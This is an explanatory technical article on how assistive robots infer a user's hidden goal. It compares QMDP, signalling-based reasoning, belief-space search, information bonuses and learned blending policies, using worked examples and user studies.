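m b / ( m b + k (1 − b) )

When a wrong guess about either goal is equally bad, the person can't correct the robot if b is below k/(k + m). If the same actions are best for both goals, k equals m and the robot learns nothing. For example, the person doesn't care where the shape stands, so placing the first block reveals nothing about which shape they want.

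### How one round of reasoning removes the ceiling

The remedy is to change how the robot interprets the person's action. It reasons in four steps:

1. Imagine a person who works towards the goal and ignores the robot.
2. Imagine a literal robot that interprets actions as if they came from that person, and responds with some randomness.
3. Imagine a second person who predicts the literal robot's response and chooses the action that leads to the best joint result.
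4. Treat the real user as this second person, update the belief, and choose the action with the best average value over the goals.

The last step still uses the QMDP rule. Only the probabilities that the robot assigns to the user's inputs are different.

The table shows the example worked out for b = 0.2, with a moderately random literal robot (noise parameter 1). The last two columns give the expected points for the second person in step 3.

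| Person's block | Chance that the literal robot adds its block at the side | Points if the person wants wide | Points if the person wants tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the side | 34% | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | 88% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A person does better by starting at the side if they want the wide shape and on top if they want the tall one, so the two goals now lead to different actions. A robot that expects the person to reason this way becomes certain of the wide shape when it sees a block at the side, as long as it initially gave that shape a probability above zero, and it then completes the right shape.

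Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable if every goal has at least one action that signals it and no other goal, and if giving that signal doesn't reduce the reward the pair can achieve. They prove that one round of this reasoning then gives an optimal strategy for the whole game. After the signal, the robot knows the goal, so the pair earns as much as if the robot had known it from the start, which is the most any pair can earn.

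This is the condition for a zero gap, applied to two players. Action-separability is sufficient but not necessary. The first block reveals nothing, so the game is not action-separable at the start. But both shapes include that block, one above it and one beside it, so the pair loses nothing by placing the first two blocks before the person gives the signal.

An algorithm can check whether a game is action-separable in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player. Like QMDP, it needs the known-goal values first.

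### What the proof requires of people

The proof applies in the limit of perfectly rational people, who always notice which action is better, however small the difference. In the table, someone who wants the tall shape gains 0.44 points by starting on top. If the literal robot in step 2 is much less random, with a noise parameter of 10, the advantage for each goal shrinks to about 0.0025 points, which a real person probably wouldn't act on. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that, when b is below 1/3, the precision a person needs grows exponentially as the literal robot becomes less random.

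Moderate mistakes still matter with the more favourable setting in the table. If the person's own rationality parameter is 5, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.71, which is enough to correct the robot. If the parameter is 1, the belief rises only to 0.31, and the robot builds the tall shape as before.

A different problem is that the robot can misread a person who doesn't try to signal. Someone who wants the tall shape may put the first of the two remaining blocks at the side, since either order works. The robot would then infer that they want the wide shape. Suppose 80 per cent of people want the tall shape and half of them start at the side. The robot then builds the wrong shape in 40 per cent of all tasks. A literal robot with the same starting belief would always build the tall shape and be wrong in 20 per cent. The new method does better only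 if fewer than a quarter of the people who want the tall shape start at the side.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier criticism that this kind of reasoning may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about people, but answer that it gives people more control even when the assumptions are wrong. Someone who has learned how the robot interprets each action can always get the shape they want, whereas with the literal robot some people have no action that works. This advantage matters more for someone who uses the same robot every day than for someone using it for the first time.

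They test the method by computing the robot's beliefs in the block example for many starting probabilities and levels of rationality. The test involves no human participants, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show whether people would signal in this way.

Many assistance tasks are also not action-separable. Action separability requires a different signal for each goal, so a person with four arrow keys can't signal five goals in one step. A joystick offers many more directions, but using them to signal a goal usually means departing from the best push toward it. If two bites lie one behind the other, the best push for both is straight ahead, and a user who pushes to one side to mark the farther bite moves the fork off course. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work problems in which one action narrows down the goals without identifying a single one.

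## Which methods do value information, and do they help more?

Planners that value information account for what the robot will learn before it chooses its later actions. Some simulate the user's future inputs and update the robot's belief about the goal after each one, while others add a reward for actions likely to change that belief. Both approaches clearly beat QMDP on a test problem without a human user. The evidence that they help people more is weaker, because the main studies with people compared them with other kinds of assistance, not with QMDP.

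### Searching over future beliefs

A planner can apply the exact equation for a few steps and then use QMDP. It builds a tree that branches on each action the robot could take and then on each input the user might give next. At the end of each branch, it computes the belief with Bayes' rule and estimates the remaining cost, for which it can use the lowest QMDP score.

In the spearing example, looking one push further is enough to correct QMDP's mistake. After one left push, QMDP waits because it scores holding still at 5 seconds and spearing A at 5.64. The tree search instead works out what the next push could do. Another left push, with probability 0.66, would raise the belief in A to 0.88, where the lowest QMDP score is 4.74. A right push would lower it to 0.43, where the lowest score is 5. Holding still now scores

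1 + 0.66 × 4.74 + 0.34 × 5 = 5.83

This is more than 5.64, so the robot spears A, as it would under the exact plan. The average time for the whole task falls from 7.7 to 6.5 seconds.

The search can also stop there. QMDP never overestimates the expected time, so waiting must take at least 5.83 seconds on average, and searching deeper could not make it better than spearing. Planners can discard many branches this way. On the grid with the silent user, one level of search likewise makes the robot ask its question instead of waiting forever.

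A complete tree quickly becomes too large. With 12 movements and 100 possible joystick readings, each belief leads to 1,200 others, so three levels contain about 1.7 billion. If the arm chooses a movement 50 times a second, those three levels cover only the next 0.06 seconds.

Practical planners therefore sample possible futures. *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues, 2016) describes the programs POMCP and DESPOT as the fastest of their time for planning while the robot acts. POMCP repeatedly draws a hidden state from the belief and simulates a future from it, favouring branches that have gone well so far. It can handle very large problems, but it is sometimes too greedy and its worst-case performance is extremely poor. DESPOT draws a fixed number of futures in advance and searches the tree they form, which gives a much better worst-case guarantee.

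Hindsight optimization also samples futures, but it plans for each one separately. POMCP and DESPOT must choose the same action in all futures that the robot cannot yet tell apart. Information has value in their search because an input that separates two futures lets the planner choose a different action for each.

In their experiments, Chen and colleagues gave these planners one second per decision, while the assistive arm makes 50 decisions a second. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, concludes that sampling has made POMDP planning practical for many realistic robot tasks, although the resulting plans are not optimal. An engineer could also use a slow search to decide once a second whether to ask, wait or assist, and use QMDP to choose the individual movements.

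### A bonus for changing the belief

Chen and colleagues propose a method that avoids searching over beliefs. It applies to problems in which the hidden part of the state stays constant or changes in a predictable way, a class they call POMDP-lite. Hidden-goal MDPs belong to it, and one of their examples is an assistant that helps a cook without knowing which dish the cook has in mind. Each action earns a bonus for the change in belief that it is likely to cause:

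bonus = β × expected value of Σ_g |b′(g) − b(g)|

Here b′ is the belief after the next observation, and β sets the size of the bonus.

One could subtract this bonus from each QMDP score. A robot choosing between pointing its camera at the user's face and at the plate would then choose the face. In the spearing example, though, the robot already waits too long under QMDP, and a bonus for waiting would make it wait even longer.

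Chen and colleagues avoid this by averaging the rewards and transition probabilities over the hidden possibilities, instead of averaging the known-goal action values. This gives a single MDP, which they solve as though the belief will never change. Without the bonus, the feeding robot would plan as if waiting taught it nothing, so it would spear a bite at random. Because the plan leaves out learning, the bonus has to account for all of its value.

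At the start of the spearing example, one push changes the two probabilities by a combined 0.5 on average. Holding still therefore earns a bonus of 0.5β but adds one second, so the robot waits only if β is above 2. The expected change from another push falls to 0.40 after a left push and 0.35 after a right push. With β at 2.2, the robot waits for one push and then spears a bite, as it should. With β at 1.5 it never waits, and with β at 3 it waits for at least two pushes.

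The right β depends on the task's costs, and the engineer has to find it by trial. Chen and colleagues tuned it before each experiment. They prove that the method acts almost optimally in all but a limited number of steps, but the proof requires a far larger β than they used. For a problem with 100 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, it would require a β of 16 million, ignoring a constant factor.

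The proof also assumes that the bonus for an action never rises as the robot learns. Noisy joystick inputs break this assumption. If a right push follows a left one, the two nearly cancel, and the expected change from a further push goes back up from 0.40 to 0.49.

The averaged MDP depends on the belief, so the planner has to solve a new one whenever the belief changes, while QMDP can compute its tables in advance. With value iteration, the time per solution grows with the number of actions, the square of the number of physical states and the square of the number of goals. For large problems, Chen and colleagues used a sampling method with the same one-second limit.

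They compared the planners on RockSample, in which a rover doesn't know which rocks are worth collecting. The rover can use a step to take a sensor reading of a rock, and the reading is more accurate from nearby. The table gives the average rewards.

| Planner | 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 11 × 11 grid, 11 rocks | 20 × 20 grid, 20 rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged MDP without a bonus | 15.1 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
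| QMDP | 17.6 | 16.1 | Too large |
| POMCP | 20.0 | 20.1 | 12.1 |
| DESPOT | 20.8 | 21.1 | 12.6 |
| Averaged MDP with the bonus | 21.0 | 21.5 | 16.8 |

On the 11 × 11 grid, the planner with the bonus earned about a third more than QMDP. Without the bonus, the same planner did worse than QMDP, so the bonus accounts for most of its success.

The results were different in a version of Battleship, where the player fires at hidden ships and learns after each shot whether it hit. On a 10 × 10 board, the averaged MDP scored 57.5 without the bonus and 58.2 with it, while POMCP scored 57.4. Every useful shot also provides information, so a planner that ignores the value of information loses little. Javdani and colleagues make the same argument about a user who keeps steering.

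### Getting more from the user's input

In shared autonomy, most of the information about the goal comes from the user, so a robot can also try to make the user's next input more informative. In *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) developed a controller that balances moving towards the inferred goal with moving to places where the user's input will reduce the robot's uncertainty.

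Gopinath, Thompson and Argall (2022), in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, give a formula for a similar trade-off. The robot looks for the state x with the highest value of

D(x) = I(u; g | x) − λ Σ_g b(g) × distance from x to g

The first term is the mutual information between the user's next input and the goal, which is how much that input is expected to reduce the entropy of the belief. The second is the average distance to the goals, weighted by the belief, much like the average cost that QMDP uses. λ sets how much information is worth a given distance.

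Gopinath and colleagues designed the method for people who steer with a sip-and-puff device, which they operate by breathing into or out of a tube and which controls movement along one axis at a time. Suppose the hand on the grid is at (0,0), with A to the north-west and B to the north-east. If the device controls north and south, the user pushes north for either goal, so the input doesn't help the robot tell them apart. One accurate input identifies the goal if the device controls east and west, because the user pushes west for A and east for B. The robot can switch the device to east and west without moving the hand, so it can gather information without the awkward detours that concerned Javdani and colleagues.

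However, the formula measures how much the robot will learn, not how useful that knowledge is. Finding out which of two neighbouring bites the user wants counts as much as finding out which end of the table they want. On the grid, the robot doesn't need to know the goal until it reaches (0,4), and the user may well reveal it on the way. In that case, an exact planner would place little or no value on learning it sooner.

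The robot also has to estimate the mutual information for every state it considers. The simulated task that Gopinath and colleagues used has 100 locations, eight orientations and three control modes, or 2,400 combinations. They saved time by searching only a small area around the robot and looking only one user input ahead.

### Sidekicks in games

Computer games offer a simple setting for comparing assistants, because a game character can help a player without the difficulties of a physical arm. In *CAPIR*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011) built a dog character that helps a human player trap three ghosts in a maze. Only the player can shoot, so the dog has to cut off a ghost's escape without knowing which ghost the player is after.

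The dog chooses its moves by the QMDP rule. For each ghost, the software solves an MDP that contains only the player, the dog and that ghost. In a maze with 100 squares, planning for all three ghosts at once would involve 10 billion states, while the three separate problems have 3 million in total. The software also allows for players who change their minds. In one illustration, a player has an 80 per cent chance of staying with the same ghost at each step, so the dog never becomes too certain to notice a switch.

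Twenty graduate students played five levels twice, once with this dog and once with a dog controlled by an expert human player, without knowing which was which. On the first three levels, they rated the software at least as good as the expert more than half the time. On the fifth and largest level, games with the software took 4.3 per cent longer than games with the expert.

The software had more trouble on the fourth level, where one route through the maze could lead to any of the three ghosts. The software took several turns to work out which ghost the player wanted, and the human expert closed in sooner. A planner that valued information might have done better. But the expert may have been better at interpreting the player's movements, in which case a better user model would also have closed the gap. The study compared QMDP with a person, not another planner, so we can't tell which explanation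 is right.

A year later, *POMCoP*, by Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, described a sidekick that plans over beliefs. It predicts how each action will affect its understanding of the player, so it can choose actions that reveal what the player intends as well as actions that hedge. Macindoe's doctoral thesis extends the approach by adding communication to the sidekick's possible actions and running several tree searches in parallel. Unlike the QMDP dog, which would have no reason to ask even if it could, such a sidekick could ask the player on the fourth level which ghost to chase if the answer was worth the interruption.

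### Two studies of robots that seek information

Gopinath and colleagues tested their method with nine people, who used a sip-and-puff device to steer a simulated robot to one of three or four goals. The person and the robot took turns. On its turn, the robot went to the most informative nearby state if its belief about the goal was uncertain, and otherwise moved towards the most likely goal. In the comparison condition, it moved towards the most likely goal whether or not its belief was uncertain, or towards the average position of the most likely goals if several were tied. In both conditions, the robot blended its commands with the user's during the user's turns.

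Over 432 trials, people finished sooner when the robot sought information (p < 0.05). They also switched control modes less often (p < 0.01) and took fewer turns (p < 0.001). They succeeded in 93 per cent of trials, compared with 90 per cent in the other condition. They rated the workload about the same in both conditions.

Participants thought that the information-seeking robot worked out their goal faster, but that the other robot was better at helping them move towards it. People can see a robot heading for their goal, but the benefit of a sidestep or a change of mode comes later and is easier to miss.

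The study shows that seeking information can beat acting on a best guess when the user's input is very limited. It doesn't show that seeking information beats QMDP, which would have averaged over all the goals and might have made useful progress while the belief was still uncertain.

Brooks and Szafir tested their controller with people who were doing another task at the same time. Such users can't steer continuously, so a robot should gain the most from seeking information in this situation. Both the balanced controller and a conventional goal-oriented one made the task faster than unassisted control and helped the system identify the goal. But Brooks and Szafir describe trade-offs between the two controllers, and neither was better in every respect.

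### Learned policies

A neural network can learn to assist by trial and error, with the belief as one of its inputs. Whether it learns to seek information depends on its training. Many such methods make QMDP's assumption, but Abdulsamad and colleagues simulate how the belief will change along with everything else, so the training rewards actions that bring useful observations without a separate bonus. The simulation takes a lot of computation because every simulated history needs its own set of samples to represent the belief. With 100 histories, 100 samples for each and 50 time steps, one round of training takes 500,000 simulated steps. Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on standard control problems without human users.

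In January 2026, Farhadi and colleagues presented a blending system designed for assistance, in which a network sets the weight of an expert command. Twelve people used it to steer a cursor around obstacles and also tried four alternatives.

| Control method | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.4 s |
| Weight set by the user | 86.8% | 4.5 s |
| Deep Q-learning, which infers the goal only implicitly | 89.8% | 5.6 s |
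| Copilot that steps in only when its action seems better | 92.5% | 5.1 s |
| Farhadi and colleagues' system | 98.3% | 3.3 s |

The alternatives did not include QMDP or a planner that searches over beliefs. In a separate test, a hindsight-optimization controller supplied the expert command. It succeeded every time on its own, and the full system succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time with its help. But Farhadi and colleagues describe the expert as an oracle, so it probably knew the goal, and its perfect score is weak evidence of how well hindsight optimization works when the goal is hidden.

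Training could in principle reward this system for gathering information. It runs through whole episodes and updates the belief after each simulated input, so assisting less at first can lead to better assistance later if the user's next movements reveal the goal. But the network can only change the weight of the expert command, so it can't ask a question or switch the user's control mode, and it can't move to an informative place unless the expert command already leads there.

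The network's assistance weight averaged 0.28 at the beginning of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. The network may have learned that early inputs are informative, or only that helping with the wrong goal does harm. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Success fell from 94.9 to 81.5 per cent when the prediction part stayed fixed, so training goal prediction together with the assistance matters.

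### Do people mind being asked?

Javdani and colleagues warn that questions can frustrate users, citing a 2011 paper by Guillory and Bilmes and a 2014 review by Amershi and colleagues, both about programs that learn by asking people for information. In one study described in the review, people teaching a robot simple concepts were annoyed by its constant stream of questions. Their situation differs from that of someone who wants lunch and is asked one question about it.

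A planner that values information will not ask constantly if its cost function includes the user's annoyance at being asked. In the spearing example, a robot that already knows the goal takes 4 seconds, so a truthful answer can save at most the robot's average time without it minus 4 seconds.

| How well the user's pushes reveal the goal | Best average time without asking | Most that an answer can be worth |
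|---|---|---|
| No pushes | 7 s | 3 s |
| Noisy pushes, as in the original example | 6.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Pushes that are right 95% of the time | 5.3 s | 1.3 s |

With noisy pushes, asking a question that takes one second saves a net 1.5 seconds per bite. If being interrupted bothers the user as much as a 1.5-second delay, that benefit disappears. It might be better to ask whether the user wants to eat all the carrots first. If the answer settles the next ten bites, it saves up to 25 seconds, before subtracting the time spent asking, and the user is interrupted only once.

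The question also has to be easy to answer. If the user answers incorrectly one time in five, the robot takes 5.2 seconds after hearing the answer, and the answer can save at most 1.3 seconds instead of 2.5.

The objection is stronger when the robot gathers information by moving. Participants in the study by Gopinath and colleagues felt that the robot helped them more when it went straight for its best guess, even though they finished later. A designer who cares about the user's satisfaction as well as speed should count that feeling against a detour.

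### When the extra planning is worthwhile

QMDP is a reasonable choice when the user steers continuously and a few inputs are enough to identify the goal, especially if the goals overlap. If the user will reveal the goal before the routes separate, asking about it has no benefit, even if the question is easy to answer.

Planning to gather information helps more when the user can give only occasional or very limited input, for example because they use a sip-and-puff device or are busy with another task. It also helps more when the goals require different movements from the start and a wrong move is hard to undo. In these cases, the robot needs an easy way to learn the user's goal, such as asking a short question, changing the control mode or looking at the user's face. If it has none, a belief planner can still avoid waiting for information it won't get.

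Computing time matters less if the robot doesn't have to consider asking a question in every cycle. An arm that compares one question with its current plan once a second needs to search only a small tree. QMDP can keep the arm moving in the meantime, and its scores can be used as the estimates at the ends of the branches.
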